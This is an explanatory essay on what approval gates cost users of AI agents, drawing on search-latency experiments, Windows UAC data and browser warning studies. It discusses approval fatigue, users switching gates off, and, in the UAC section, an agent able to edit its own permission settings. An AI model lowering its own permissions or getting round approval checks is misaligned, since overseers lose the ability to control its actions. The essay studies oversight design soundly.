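# What Users Lose While an AI Agent Waits for Approval

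## What an approval gate costs the person who waits

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and the surrounding software carries them out, such as running commands, editing files, filling in web forms, sending messages and spending money. Some of these actions are hard to undo, so most production systems let a human operator step in at certain points, according to *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of the software around language models. In one common pattern, the agent acts and a person inspects the result afterwards. In others, the agent pauses before every consequential action, or only when a warning sign appears, such as sensitive data or an irreversible step. These pauses are called approval gates, and the agent may not act until a person or another system approves.

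Suppose a developer at an online shop asks a coding agent at 10:00 to fix a fault that charges some customers twice. At 10:06 the agent stops to ask permission to install a testing library. The developer is watching, so she notices within five seconds, reads the request for ten and approves it. At 10:14 the agent stops again, before it deletes and rebuilds a test database. By then she is working on a budget report, and she doesn't see the request until 10:26. She takes a minute to check that the database is the test copy, not the live one, approves the request, and needs three more minutes to find her place in the report. At 10:35 the fix is ready to go live, but the shop requires a colleague to approve it first. He is in a meeting and doesn't open the request until 11:20. He reads the change for five minutes and approves it, and the agent finishes at 11:26.

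The agent worked for a little under 23 of those 86 minutes and was idle for the other 63. Nobody was looking at the request for 57 of those idle minutes.

### Response delay, decision time and interruption cost

Response delay is the time between the agent's request and the moment someone starts to look at it. It was five seconds for the library, twelve minutes for the database and 45 minutes for the release. Decision time is the time the approver spends reading the request and deciding. Interruption cost is the time and attention lost in leaving other work to answer a request and then returning to it. For the developer, this was at least the three minutes over her budget report. Friction is everything the user loses to a gate, which is the total of these three parts.

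Other fields make similar distinctions. *Introducing ROADS* (2025), an experiment on controlling automated vehicles remotely at road works, measures response delay as "neglected time", the time between a stopped vehicle's request and the operator starting work on it. This time grew as requests multiplied. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) proposes tests for software that reads bank statements and invoices, with queueing delay and service time reported separately. For agents in financial firms, *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes timing both the acknowledgment of a handover and the arrival of "competent control", since a person who has opened a request may still need time to understand it.

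A forecast that leaves out waiting time can be badly wrong. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) estimated how many unmanned aircraft one operator can supervise. Adding waiting times to the model reduced the predicted capacity by up to 67 per cent. The waits occurred mainly because operators lost situation awareness, meaning that they no longer had a clear picture of what their aircraft were doing.

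The parts also have different remedies. A louder notification shortens only the response delay, while a clearer request shortens only the decision time. In an experiment in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), reviewers decided faster when the screen stated what an agent's action would lead to than when they had to work it out from the evidence, although the result was quite uncertain.

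The decision itself seems to take little time. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026), a study of people who completed web tasks alongside an agent, put human intervention time at 23.9 seconds in one case and 13.8 seconds in another. Participants still gave a neutral rating of 4.05 when asked whether the agent had made them faster. The study attributes much of that rating to the agent's own slow steps, so friction at approval gates can't fully explain it.

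Response times have a much longer tail. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) collected about 4,300 sessions in which 43 developers used the coding agents Claude Code and Codex for their daily work. The median gap before the user's next message was 1.4 minutes, but one gap in ten lasted longer than 20.6 minutes, and the mean was 46.7 minutes. These gaps include reading, thinking, typing and going home for the night, so they don't measure approval waits, but they give an idea of how often developers are away.

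Waits for approval of single commands probably appear elsewhere in the same logs, as time around a tool call that the tool's own running time does not explain. For Codex, this unexplained time totalled about 78 hours over 253,000 calls. The median was 0.13 seconds, but the slowest one per cent of calls each had at least ten seconds of it. Zhu and colleagues suspect that approvals of shell commands, by people or by software, caused the slow ones. This remains a hypothesis because the unexplained time also includes start-up and scheduling.

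### Abandonment, workarounds and habituation

Abandonment is giving up a task, or not starting it, because of the wait. A workaround is a change of settings or habits that avoids future approval requests, so the work gets done without the check.

Abandonment is hard to observe because a task that nobody starts leaves no log entry, but a motive for it is easy to find. Zhu and Cai (2026) point out in their review of the field, *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, that confirming every action can eliminate the value of delegation. A user who gains nothing by delegating has little reason to keep doing it.

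Workarounds leave more traces, and some require only a change of settings. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes five permission levels in Claude Code, from a default that prompts for everything dangerous to a mode with no gates. Not every workaround is reckless. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (2026), a study of people who use the agent OpenClaw, reports on a user who kept a single gate on outgoing messages, "nothing sends without a human", and let the rest of the run proceed without approval. This may well be the better arrangement, since it keeps the check on the step that reaches other people.

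Users can also keep answering approval prompts but stop reading them. This decline in attention as a prompt recurs is called habituation, and product makers call it approval fatigue. It pushes decision time towards zero, so a gate can appear to take little time on a time sheet because nobody is checking anything. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* argues that if approvals are a formality, the agent is more autonomous than the firm's policy states. It recommends recording how often reviewers reject or edit a proposal, and planting wrong proposals to see whether reviewers notice. Software blocks the planted proposals before they take effect.

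Such a test measures the catch rate, the share of harmful actions that a reviewer stops. A reviewer can also make a false stop by blocking a harmless action, in which case the user has waited and still doesn't get the work done. Both figures are necessary because a reviewer who refuses everything has a perfect catch rate. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, participants with the clearer screen approved slightly fewer harmless requests than those who had only a log. By the paper's criteria, an interface is not a success if it works by getting people to reject everything.

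The same two rates apply to an automated reviewer, a model that approves or blocks an agent's actions in place of the user. It removes most of the response delay because it is always available, but that doesn't establish whether it catches as much as an attentive person or more than a tired one.

### Who waits and who pays

The shop's three gates had the same purpose and very different bills, because the approver was in a different position each time.

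| Arrangement | Response delay | Decision time | Interruption cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user approves and watches | Seconds | The user's | Small, since the user has no other work open |
| The user approves but is doing something else | Minutes or more; the user's task stands still | The user's | The user's, at every request |
| A second person approves while the user waits | The user's, possibly for hours | The second person's, while the user goes on waiting | The second person's, and the user's on returning to the task |

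A user who watches the agent loses little time at each gate but a lot over the whole run, because they also sit at the screen between requests. Users watch few tasks from start to finish. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026), a study of short waits on agents, recorded for each wait when the participant was on the agent's browser tab and when they were away. The developer at the shop stopped watching sometime between 10:06 and 10:14.

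A user who has turned to other work depends on the request reaching them. The people in *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* objected when the agent asked again about a step they had already approved, or asked in a place where they could not answer, but they did not object to requests as such. One of them ran OpenClaw on a machine without a screen, where the approval dialogs never appeared. That user kept a browser window open to authorise each step by hand, and so went back to watching the agent instead of doing other things.

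When someone else has to approve an action, the user no longer controls the length of the wait. In *Agent-First Tool API* (2026), a design for company software, the system saves the action exactly as the agent proposed it, sends a request to the designated approver, suspends the action and returns an estimated waiting time. If the approver agrees, the agent resumes from the same point. Otherwise it receives the approver's reasons and can pass them on to the user. A user who knows that an answer will take an hour can plan around it, but the estimate gives the approver no more reason to answer quickly. The colleague in the meeting could have shortened the delay, but he would have had to interrupt what he was doing for the developer's benefit.

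### Idle agents and lost time

An agent can wait an hour for approval without its user losing an hour. In the sessions that Zhu and colleagues logged, waiting for the human made up 92.3 per cent of all clock time, but nobody was sitting idle for most of it. The median session had no such wait. A small number of sessions, left open for hours or days, account for most of the total, and capping each wait at one hour lowers the share to 64.3 per cent.

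Many agents work on tasks that can tolerate delay. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) reports that 66 per cent of the deployed agents in its survey were allowed to take minutes or longer to respond, and another 17 per cent had no explicit limit. Much of the work ran in the background, such as preparing insurance approvals for clinicians. The survey covered the agents' speed, not approval waits, but these also do little harm while nobody needs the result. Under the design in *Agent-First Tool API*, the agent can work on other tasks until the answer comes, though this doesn't shorten the wait for the user who needs the suspended task.

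The user's loss depends on when the result is due. Suppose an agent begins a job at 18:00, stops for permission at 18:10, and the user finds the request at 9:00 the next morning. The response delay is almost fifteen hours. If three hours of work remain after the approval and the user needed the result at 9:00, she loses three hours. If she needs it on Friday, she loses only the minute it takes to answer. The shop's 45-minute wait did harm for a different reason: the fault kept charging customers twice while the repair sat in the queue. The same wait would have done almost no harm if the agent had been correcting a spelling mistake on a help page.

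### The expected-loss rule

Whether a gate is worth its friction depends on what it prevents. Expected loss is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size, and the simplest rule is to ask for review when the expected loss exceeds the cost of the review:

p × L > c

A review is worth having when the expected loss, pL, exceeds the cost of review, c, where p is the probability of harm and L is its size. If a command has a one in a hundred chance of destroying work worth $2,000, the expected loss is $20, so a $5 review is worth having. The review threshold, the probability above which an action needs approval, is c divided by L, or 0.25 per cent in this example.

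*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) derives when an agent should hand a decision to a human instead of acting on its own prediction. In the model, a correct action costs nothing, a wrong one has an error cost, and handing over always has a labour cost. The agent should hand over when its probability of error is greater than the labour cost divided by the error cost. If a mistake costs four times as much as a review, the threshold is 25 per cent. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses the economics of delegation to reach the same rule when one unreviewed error does not lead to others. The rule is to review every action if the expected harm of an unreviewed action is greater than the cost of reviewing it, and to review none otherwise. According to the book, nobody has estimated the quantities in its model for a real deployment.

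Both versions assume that the human reviewer stops every harmful action and blocks no harmless one, so the only thing to weigh against the harm is the burden of asking. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) instead models a reviewer who becomes less reliable as requests increase. In that model, lowering the threshold sends more actions for approval and makes each review less reliable.

The other loosely defined term is c, which DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju define as the time and effort required of the human. This definition works well enough when the user is watching and approves in seconds, because the reviewer's time and the user's wait are nearly the same. They differ when a second person approves. The colleague at the shop spent five minutes on the release, while the developer waited fifty minutes for it. If c covers only his five minutes, the rule requires approval at a much lower level of risk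 than if c also covers her wait. The gap between the two thresholds depends on how much a minute of her wait is worth.

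## Delays added to web search on purpose

Asking people what a minute of their waiting is worth gives unreliable answers. Google and Microsoft, which runs Bing, studied a similar problem by slowing search results for some users and counting what those users did next. Both companies presented such experiments in 2009. The longest delay they reported was two seconds, far less than the 45 minutes that the release at the online shop spent in the queue. But each experiment had a comparison group that got results at the usual speed, and ordinary records of agent use have no such group.

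### Google's missing searches

*Speed Matters for Google Web Search* (Brutlag, 2009) reports tests in which Google's servers paused for a fixed time when handling searches from one group of users. The pause came before the server did any work, after it had sent the top of the page, or after it had sent the adverts. Brutlag then compared the number of daily searches per user in this group with the number in a comparison group.

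| Where the pause came | Length of the pause | Length of the test | Change in daily searches per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any work | 50 milliseconds | 4 weeks | No effect reported |
| Before any work | 100 milliseconds | 4 weeks | −0.20% |
| After the top of the page | 200 milliseconds | 6 weeks | −0.29% |
| After the top of the page | 400 milliseconds | 6 weeks | −0.59% |
| After the adverts | 200 milliseconds | 4 weeks | −0.30% |

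These percentages are small, but the delays were also short. For someone who searches ten times a day, a 400-millisecond delay per search adds less than three minutes of waiting over six weeks. At the average rate in the table, that person would also make two or three fewer searches in that time.

The delays reduced searches more as the weeks passed. Among users whom Google could follow from the first day, the 400-millisecond pause reduced searches by 0.44 per cent in the first three weeks and by 0.74 per cent in the next three. (*Speed Matters*, Brutlag's 2009 blog post, gives 0.76 per cent for the second period.) With the 200-millisecond pause, the reduction grew from 0.22 to 0.36 per cent. In the five weeks after Google removed the longer pause, the users who had experienced it still made 0.21 per cent fewer searches than the comparison group, so part of the effect outlasted the delay.

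Deliberate delays can reveal abandonment that ordinary logs miss, because the comparison group shows roughly how many searches the slowed users would have made. It can't show what happened to the missing searches. DBTA's *Experiments in Web Search Performance*, a trade magazine column, suggests that users either went to another search engine or didn't bother to search.

A third possibility is that they got more out of each search. *Understanding and Leveraging the Impact of Response Latency on User Behaviour* (Bai, Arapakis and colleagues, 2017) reviews an experiment in which people whose search interface took more effort to use made fewer queries but opened more documents for each one, although most of the experiment's results were not statistically significant. Brutlag's assumption that more searches mean more satisfied users, all else being equal, is plausible for a half-second delay on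 an unchanged page, but people who search less may still find what they need.

### Bing's longer delays

Eric Schurman of Microsoft presented Bing's tests in June 2009 at Velocity, a web performance conference. Bing sent some of its users to a separate test system, according to *Microsoft affirms the importance of web performance* (Chris, 2010), a blog post by the chief engineer of a company that sells load-testing software. Bing recorded how long these users took to choose a result, how often they refined a search, how satisfied they were and how much revenue they brought in.

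*Do Small Changes in Performance Really Matter?* (2009) reports that a two-second delay reduced searches per user by 1.8 per cent and revenue per user by 4.3 per cent. Souders, who ran the performance side of the conference, gives the same revenue figure in *OmniTI and performance koolaid*. WPO Stats' *Performance studies related to "2009"* reports a 2.8 per cent fall in revenue for a one-second delay. All three are second-hand summaries of a talk, so they deserve less weight than Brutlag's written report.

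Revenue per user also measures Microsoft's loss rather than the user's, so the time people took to act is a better guide to what users lost. When Bing added one second to page loading, users took almost two seconds longer to respond, according to a DBTA column. If that figure is right, the added delay itself accounts for only about half of the lost time. The column attributes the rest to reduced focus and attention, which would make it a small version of the time people lose when they are interrupted, though slower responses alone don't prove that explanation.

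*Seven Rules of Thumb for Web Site Experimenters* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes a later test at Bing with much shorter delays. For two weeks, Bing slowed its responses to a tenth of its users by 100 milliseconds and to another tenth by 250. Each 100 milliseconds of delay reduced revenue by about 0.6 per cent. The 250-millisecond delay reduced revenue by about 1.5 per cent and the share of results that people clicked by 0.25 per cent.

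The loss per millisecond was therefore nearly three times that in the two-second test of 2009. Kohavi and colleagues found that a straight line fits the effect of different delays at Bing well, but this can't hold over every range, because in the 2009 figures the first second cut revenue by 2.8 per cent and the next by only another 1.5. They also warn that the result of a slowdown test may change if the site's speed or audience does.

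The effect also depends on which part of the page comes late. In another test, Bing delayed only the panel to the right of the results by 250 milliseconds. Kohavi and colleagues found no detectable effect on the main measures, even with almost 20 million users. In 2009 Bing tried sending the top of the page early, while the server was still searching. The results arrived at nearly the same time as before, yet satisfaction rose by 0.7 per cent, according to Chris. Users seem to mind a delay less when they can already see something, and they may not mind it at all when they don't need the late part.

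### Correlations between speed and sales

Many other claims about the effects of speed come from comparing visits that happened to be fast or slow. WPO Stats cites a presentation by the internet company AOL, in which visitors in the fastest tenth viewed 50 per cent more pages than those in the slowest tenth. The faster visitors may also have had newer computers, better connections or more free time. Viewing more pages could also have made their visits faster, because later pages load more quickly when they reuse images that the visitor has already downloaded.

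Comparisons of the same site before and after a speedup have a related problem, because other things may have changed too. The shopping site Shopzilla cut its loading time by five seconds, and its conversion rate, the share of visitors who go on to buy, rose by 12 per cent. But it also halved the infrastructure it needed, which suggests that the company had rebuilt much of the site, so some of the gain may have come from other parts of that work.

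An experiment that changes two things at once can mislead. Marissa Mayer, then at Google, described a test that showed thirty results on a page instead of ten. Traffic and revenue fell by 20 per cent, and she blamed the extra half-second that the page took to load. Kohavi and colleagues doubt that explanation, because their own slowdown tests suggest that half a second should reduce revenue by about 3 per cent. When Bing showed twenty results instead of ten, it made up the lost revenue by adding another advert, although this slowed the page a little more. Kohavi and colleagues recommend adding a delay and changing nothing else, so that any difference between the groups must come from the delay.

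The same caution applies to agents. Users who have switched off approval prompts may delegate more work than users who have kept them on, but they probably also have more experience and different tasks. Comparing the two groups would therefore not isolate what users lose because of the prompts.

### Limits of 0.1, 1 and 10 seconds

Designers had rules for computer response times well before search engines ran these tests. The best-known version, from the usability specialist Jakob Nielsen, goes back to a 1968 paper by Robert Miller. Coding Horror's *Speed Still Matters* quotes Nielsen's three limits. Up to about 0.1 seconds, the system seems to react instantly. Up to one second, users notice the delay but keep their train of thought. Up to ten seconds, they stay focused on the exchange, and beyond that they want to do something else while they wait.

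Miller reasoned from how people converse. *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues, 2026) interprets his analysis as suggesting that a pause of about four seconds can interrupt the flow of a conversation. The paper treats the limits of one and ten seconds as approximate regions in which the experience changes, not exact cut-offs. The limits don't estimate how many people leave, so they can't be used to measure the loss from a wait.

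Estimates of how long people will tolerate waiting also vary. Fiona Nah's 2004 study of web users put the tolerable wait for looking up information at about two seconds, and longer when the browser gave some sign of progress. Bai and colleagues review other research that put it at 7 to 11 seconds for people seeking information on the web. This wide range makes a single tolerable wait doubtful, even for opening web pages.

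Bai and colleagues ran a small controlled study of when people notice search delays. They delayed results on a fast search site and a slow one by 0 to 2.75 seconds, in quarter-second steps. Participants couldn't detect added delays under half a second but were very likely to notice those over one second. Users of the fast site noticed delays more readily because they were used to faster responses.

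All of Google's pauses were shorter than half a second, and all but the shortest reduced searching. The two studies had different participants and added the delay in different places, so they can only be compared loosely, but they suggest that a delay can change what people do before they notice it. Questionnaires may therefore be a poor way to detect the effect. In an earlier study that Bai and colleagues describe, participants used a slow and a fast search interface, with waits of one to five seconds, and then said which they preferred, with mostly inconclusive results.

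The ten-second limit is the most important one for approval gates. Agents often work for minutes before they ask for approval, so the user's attention may already be elsewhere when the request appears.

### Slower answers from a chatbot

People expect search results at once, but they may be more patient with a language model. Tan and colleagues tested this with 240 people recruited online. Each participant completed three short tasks with help from OpenAI's language model GPT-4o. About half created something new, such as a slogan or the missing section of an article. The others worked on advice, such as improving a reply to a friend considering a career change. The software held back the first word of every answer for 2, 9 or 20 seconds, depending on the group, and then showed the rest at the same speed for everyone.

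The length of the wait had no significant effect on how many prompts people sent, how often they copied text or how often they started a new chat. The kind of task mattered more, with people sending an average of 6.20 prompts in the creation tasks and 5.14 in the advice tasks. Frustration was low in every group.

The slower answers got slightly better ratings, although the same model wrote all of them. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the thoughtfulness of the answers at 5.76 after two-second waits, 6.09 after nine seconds and 6.11 after twenty. They also found the answers more useful after nine seconds than after two. Of the 140 participants who noticed a delay, 31 per cent took it as a sign that the AI was thinking or processing, and 45 per cent reported little or no effect. Only 7 per cent called the delay frustrating, worrying or disruptive, although such comments became more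 common as the waits grew longer.

Tan and colleagues' result does not necessarily contradict Google's, because their experiment could not have detected an effect that small. In the creation tasks, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the average number of prompts ran from 5.68 to 6.72, about 8 per cent on either side of the mean. That is too wide to detect a change of half a per cent. Most of the experiments that Kohavi and colleagues draw on had millions of users. Tan and colleagues' result makes a large change in prompting unlikely, at least for waits of up to 20 seconds, but a small one is still possible.

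Their participants also had a reason to stay, because they earned four dollars for completing the study in one sitting. The analysis started with people who had finished the survey, so it left out anyone who gave up halfway. Someone in the 20-second group waited less than two minutes longer in total than someone in the two-second group, in a session that typically took 25 minutes. The experiment therefore measures how people work on a task they have already agreed to finish, while Google's tests also captured whether people started another one.

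Users probably don't view a delay as favourably when it comes from an approval gate. Someone waiting for a chatbot can suppose that it is preparing a better answer, but an agent at a gate has stopped working. If a colleague has to approve the action, the user might imagine that the colleague is reviewing it carefully, although at the shop the colleague was in a meeting and hadn't opened the request.

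### Minutes for agents in production

People who build agents say much longer waits are acceptable than any of these experiments tested. *Measuring Agents in Production* found that two-thirds of deployed agents are allowed to take minutes or longer, based on answers about 53 systems. Of the 20 teams the study also interviewed in depth, 15 had agents that could run asynchronously, so nobody had to wait at the screen, and some teams collected requests and processed them hourly or overnight. The other five needed answers in real time. Two of these ran voice agents, for which delay was the biggest obstacle to deployment.

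The answers came from the people who build the agents, and users might have set tighter limits. The builders were also comparing the agents with people, which makes a slow agent easier to accept. Those interviewed said that agents taking minutes were still ten times as fast as a person doing the same work.

An approval gate can cancel that advantage. Suppose a job takes an employee 50 minutes and an agent five. If the agent then waits 45 minutes for approval, the result arrives no sooner than if the employee had done the job. The agent has still saved the employee most of the work, which may be reason enough to use it, but it hasn't helped an employee who needed the result sooner.

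A builder can infer little about approval gates from a limit on total response time without also knowing how often the agent stops and how quickly people answer. Even a long wait may do no harm if nobody needs the result yet, just as Bing's side panel could appear late with no detectable effect.

### From search delays to approval waits

Some of this evidence applies to approval gates. Google's users searched less because of delays they probably couldn't perceive, and people may likewise delegate less work because of a gate and never complain about it. A company that judges its gates only by complaints or satisfaction scores could miss the loss. The slow recovery at Google also suggests that usage may not recover fully as soon as a company removes a gate. However, a change of 0.21 per cent in web searches is weak evidence for a prediction about agents.

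The size of the effect can't be extrapolated to much longer delays. If every 100 milliseconds cost Bing 0.6 per cent of its revenue, a one-minute delay would cost it 360 per cent, which is impossible. The same calculation with Google's 400-millisecond result implies that users would make almost 90 per cent fewer searches. That is possible, but one minute is 150 times the longest delay that Google tested.

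Approval waits also require the user to act, whereas a slow search returns its results even if the user does nothing. Answering the request may interrupt the user's other work. Abandoning an agent halfway may leave the user with half-edited files to sort out, whereas skipping a search loses only one answer.

At least one of these differences favors the gate. An approval request may prevent a mistake or give the user a welcome sense of control, while the added delay in a search experiment gives the user nothing. The search figures therefore can't be used even as a lower limit on how much users lose overall because of a gate.

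The method of these search experiments is more useful here than their numbers. An agent's maker could delay every approved action by another ten minutes for a random group of consenting users, leaving the approval requests unchanged. Over the next month, it could count how many tasks each group delegated, how many tasks were left unfinished and how many users switched off the approval gate. This would separate the effect of waiting from the effect of having to answer. To estimate the effect of answering, the maker could also compare users who must approve an action with users whose agent pauses for the same time and then continues without approval.

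## Security prompts in Windows and web browsers

Unlike the experiments with slow search results, security prompts ask people to make a decision and generally don't keep them waiting. The user is usually at the screen when a prompt appears, so nearly all the friction comes from the interruption and the time spent deciding. Windows and the major web browsers have shown these prompts to enormous numbers of people, and Microsoft and Google have published some counts of how people responded.

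### User Account Control in Windows Vista

Before Windows Vista, most people used Windows through an administrator account, which can change anything on the computer, and every program they ran had the same powers. Vista introduced User Account Control (UAC), which withheld those powers from programs until the user agreed to grant them. When a program needed them, for example to install software or turn off the firewall, Windows dimmed the screen and displayed an approval prompt. Administrators could approve with a click, but people with standard accounts needed an administrator's password, so a child might have to fetch a parent.

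*User Account Control*, Fathi's October 2008 post on the Engineering Windows 7 blog, gives Microsoft's usage data. In the first months after Vista came out, people saw at least one prompt in 50 per cent of their sessions. A session ran from logging on to logging off, or for 24 hours at most. After Vista's first service pack, a large update, the figure was 33 per cent. The number of different programs and tasks that triggered prompts fell from 775,312 to 168,149.

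Microsoft had wanted that second number to fall. Many developers had written programs that demanded administrator rights without needing them, and the prompts gave them a reason to stop. But Fathi also expected fewer prompts over time because people install most of their software when a computer is new. Microsoft had its own software to fix too, since Windows itself caused about 40 per cent of the prompts. Someone who downloaded a program with Internet Explorer often got a warning from the browser and then another from UAC.

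Users asked Microsoft for a list of trusted programs that could skip Windows security prompts. According to Russinovich's *Inside Windows 7 User Account Control* (2009), Microsoft refused because developers might have added their programs to the list instead of fixing them. Users therefore kept approving programs they already trusted, partly to keep developers under pressure to rewrite them, which largely benefited future users.

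Administrators approved 89 per cent of prompts in Vista and 91 per cent after the service pack. Fathi worried that they were answering out of habit. That is plausible, but an approval rate can't establish it. Suppose five of every 1,000 prompts come from malicious software. A user who judges every prompt correctly approves 995, and a user who clicks yes without reading approves all 1,000. Their approval rates differ by only half a percentage point, even though the first user rejects all five malicious prompts and the second rejects none. Approval rates for coding agents such as Claude Code are hard to interpret for the same reason.

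A laboratory study at Microsoft provided better evidence of inattention. Only 13 per cent of participants could explain in any detail why they were seeing a UAC prompt, and some didn't remember seeing one. Fathi admitted that this was partly because the prompts were hard to decipher. When Microsoft tested new designs, 83 per cent of participants could explain the prompts.

Motiee, Hawkey and Beznosov (2010) conducted a user study and interviews to examine what people understood about Windows account types and User Account Control (UAC) prompts. All 45 participants used an administrator account, and 91 per cent didn't know the benefits of a standard account or the risks of an administrator account. By the researchers' standard, 69 per cent did not apply UAC correctly. A clearer prompt might help someone judge one request, but it can't do much for a person who doesn't know why the prompt appears.

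### Users who switched UAC off

Some users worked around the prompts by turning UAC off, and *Maximum PC*, a computer magazine, claimed that most did so almost at once. Fathi mentioned experienced users who had turned it off but gave no number. Microsoft's *What Percentage of Consumers Have UAC Enabled on Windows Vista?* (2008) had already reported contrary data from nine million sessions in late 2007. UAC was on in 88 per cent of consumer sessions, up from 84 per cent earlier.

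So UAC was off in about one session in eight. This is a share of sessions rather than people, so those who log on more often count for more. The rise from 84 to 88 per cent could have come from new buyers who never touched the setting, so it doesn't show that users switched UAC back on. Vista also made the setting hard to find, so more people probably wanted to turn off the prompts than managed to.

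Users who managed to turn UAC off lost other protections along with the prompts. Every program that an administrator ran had full rights again, and Windows disabled a protected mode that limited what a compromised Internet Explorer could do. Russinovich considered this a significant disadvantage. Vista gave people who only wanted fewer interruptions no way to keep the protections that never interrupted them. The maker of an agent faces the same design choice when deciding whether one setting should control both the approval requests and, say, the limits on which files the agent can reach.

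### Fewer prompts in Windows 7

Windows 7 offered two settings between always prompting and never prompting. Microsoft's blog update *User Account Control (UAC)* describes the one that became the default. Windows still showed a prompt when other companies' programs tried to change the system, but no longer did when users changed Windows settings themselves. Most of Windows's own programs received administrator rights without a prompt.

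Microsoft compared the old and new settings on two groups of ordinary users running an early build of Windows 7. In *Update on UAC* (2009), DeVaan reports that people found the prompts irritating and disruptive once they saw more than two in a session. One session in 6.7 passed that limit under the old setting, compared with one in 24 under the new one.

Two requests is a low number for an AI agent. The developer at the online shop received that many in eight minutes. However, DeVaan measured irritation with an operating system among people who mostly had not asked for anything risky, and users may tolerate more questions from an agent that is doing their work. Even under Vista's setting, about 85 per cent of sessions stayed within the limit, so much of UAC's reputation may have come from a fairly small share of sessions.

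The Register (2009) summed up the decision to adopt the quieter default as "Better unsecure than inconvenient." DeVaan found no meaningful difference between the groups in how often malware got onto their machines. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the post gives neither the number of participants nor the length of the test, and a small or short test would miss a modest difference in a rare event. Microsoft also counted only the infections that its own tool, Defender, had cleaned up, which leaves out any that Defender missed.

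Microsoft argued that the old setting had never been a reliable barrier. DeVaan wrote that UAC was "not a security boundary", and Russinovich argued that the new default was no more or less secure against malware than Vista's, because malware that was already running could get around either. If they were right, many of Vista's extra prompts interrupted users without protecting them much, although the prompts may have led to better software.

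Critics objected in particular that a program could lower the UAC setting in the test version of Windows 7 without the user noticing. DeVaan at first defended this, arguing that malicious software would already have to be on the computer. Readers replied that hardly anyone changes the setting more than once, so a prompt for that change would rarely interrupt anyone. Microsoft's *UAC Feedback and Follow-Up* conceded the point within days, comparing the setting to a password, which people must enter before they can change it. The readers' argument applies equally to an agent that can edit its own permission settings.

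Computerworld's *Users turning off UAC put their PCs at risk, says Microsoft* reports that on one day, nearly 23 per cent of the PCs that Microsoft found infected with certain dangerous malware had UAC disabled. Malware can switch UAC off once it has infected a PC, so some of those PCs may have lost the protection because of the infection. The figure is nearly twice the 12 per cent of sessions that had UAC off in 2007, but it therefore doesn't establish that infection was twice as likely without the prompts.

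Microsoft's *Enhance your application security with administrator protection* (2025) describes a new mode that removes silent approvals because malware can exploit them. Users must authorise every administrative operation, if possible with a face scan, a fingerprint or a PIN, and Microsoft expects that they may see more prompts. The new mode runs approved programs under a separate hidden account, which is meant to provide the real barrier that UAC lacked, so the extra friction should give users more protection than it did in Vista.

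Microsoft hoped to turn the mode on by default "very soon", but withdrew it from testing because of a reliability problem. It arrived with Windows 11 26H2 in autumn 2026, off by default, according to Mynavi News' *Windows 11 26H2で何が変わる？* (2026).

### Click-through in Firefox and Chrome

Browsers warn people away from sites listed as known sources of malware or as phishing pages, which imitate real sites to collect passwords. They also show a warning when they can't verify a site's certificate, the digital document used to prove its identity. This second kind is called an SSL warning, after the encryption protocol. The list is rarely wrong, but an SSL warning often means only that somebody forgot to renew a certificate.

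In *Alice in Warningland* (2013), Akhawe and Felt recorded more than 25 million warnings shown to people during their own browsing. They measured click-through, the share of warnings that users bypassed to reach the site.

| Type of warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware and phishing | About 10% | About 25% |
| SSL | 33% | 70% |

Even after seeing security warnings repeatedly, Firefox users obeyed nine out of ten malware and phishing warnings, which they could have dismissed with a few clicks. Security specialists had widely assumed that nearly everyone ignored such warnings.

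The difference between the rows makes sense if users have learned which warnings tend to be false. Most people who see an SSL warning on their employer's website or their own router's settings page are in no danger and have a reason to be there. People have less reason to continue to a stranger's page that is on a malware list.

The difference between the columns is harder to explain, but some of it comes from how the warnings are counted. When a user accepted a faulty certificate, Firefox by default stored the decision permanently, while Chrome showed the warning again on later visits. Suppose an employee visits an office site with a faulty certificate twenty times and always continues, but turns back at warnings on ten unfamiliar sites. With the same judgement, she clicks through 20 of 30 warnings (67 per cent) in a browser that repeats the warning, but one of 11 (9 per cent) in a browser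 that stores her first answer.

The warning's design also contributed. Firefox required more clicks to continue. Google later showed some Chrome users a close copy of Firefox's warning, without the final confirmation box, and click-through fell from about 68 to 56 per cent. Since the browser and its users were the same, the page's appearance and wording seem to account for roughly a third of the gap between the browsers. The rest may come from the remembered exceptions, the confirmation box or differences between the people who choose each browser.

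Akhawe and Felt advised designers to limit the number of warnings people see, according to CRN's *Google Chrome Users May Suffer From Attack Warning Fatigue*. One way is to remember the user's answer, which spares the employee nineteen warnings and loses little protection as long as the site stays the same. But if an attacker later takes over the site with the same certificate, the browser won't show a warning.

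### Habituation in the brain scanner and on the phone

Click-through rates don't measure whether people were paying attention. Bonnie Anderson, Anthony Vance and colleagues tried to observe attention more directly in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (2015). They showed people security warnings in a brain scanner that tracks changes in blood flow. Activity in the regions that process vision dropped sharply the second time a person saw the same warning and kept falling with further repetition. It fell much less for warnings that kept changing their appearance, which the paper calls polymorphic.

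The brain also needs less effort to recognise something familiar, so reduced visual activity doesn't prove that someone has stopped heeding a warning. Vance, Anderson and colleagues therefore ran a longer study, *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018). Attention to repeated warnings declined over a five-day working week but recovered at least partly between days. They then ran a three-week field experiment in which people installed apps on their phones and saw warnings about the permissions the apps requested. People heeded the warnings less as the weeks passed, but the decline was considerably smaller among those whose warnings changed appearance.

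The overnight recovery suggests that the spacing of prompts matters as well as their number. Ten requests in one afternoon may get less attention than two a day for a week. Changing the prompts' appearance is a less attractive remedy for users, since it presumably works by making them look longer, which adds decision time to every prompt, including the harmless ones.

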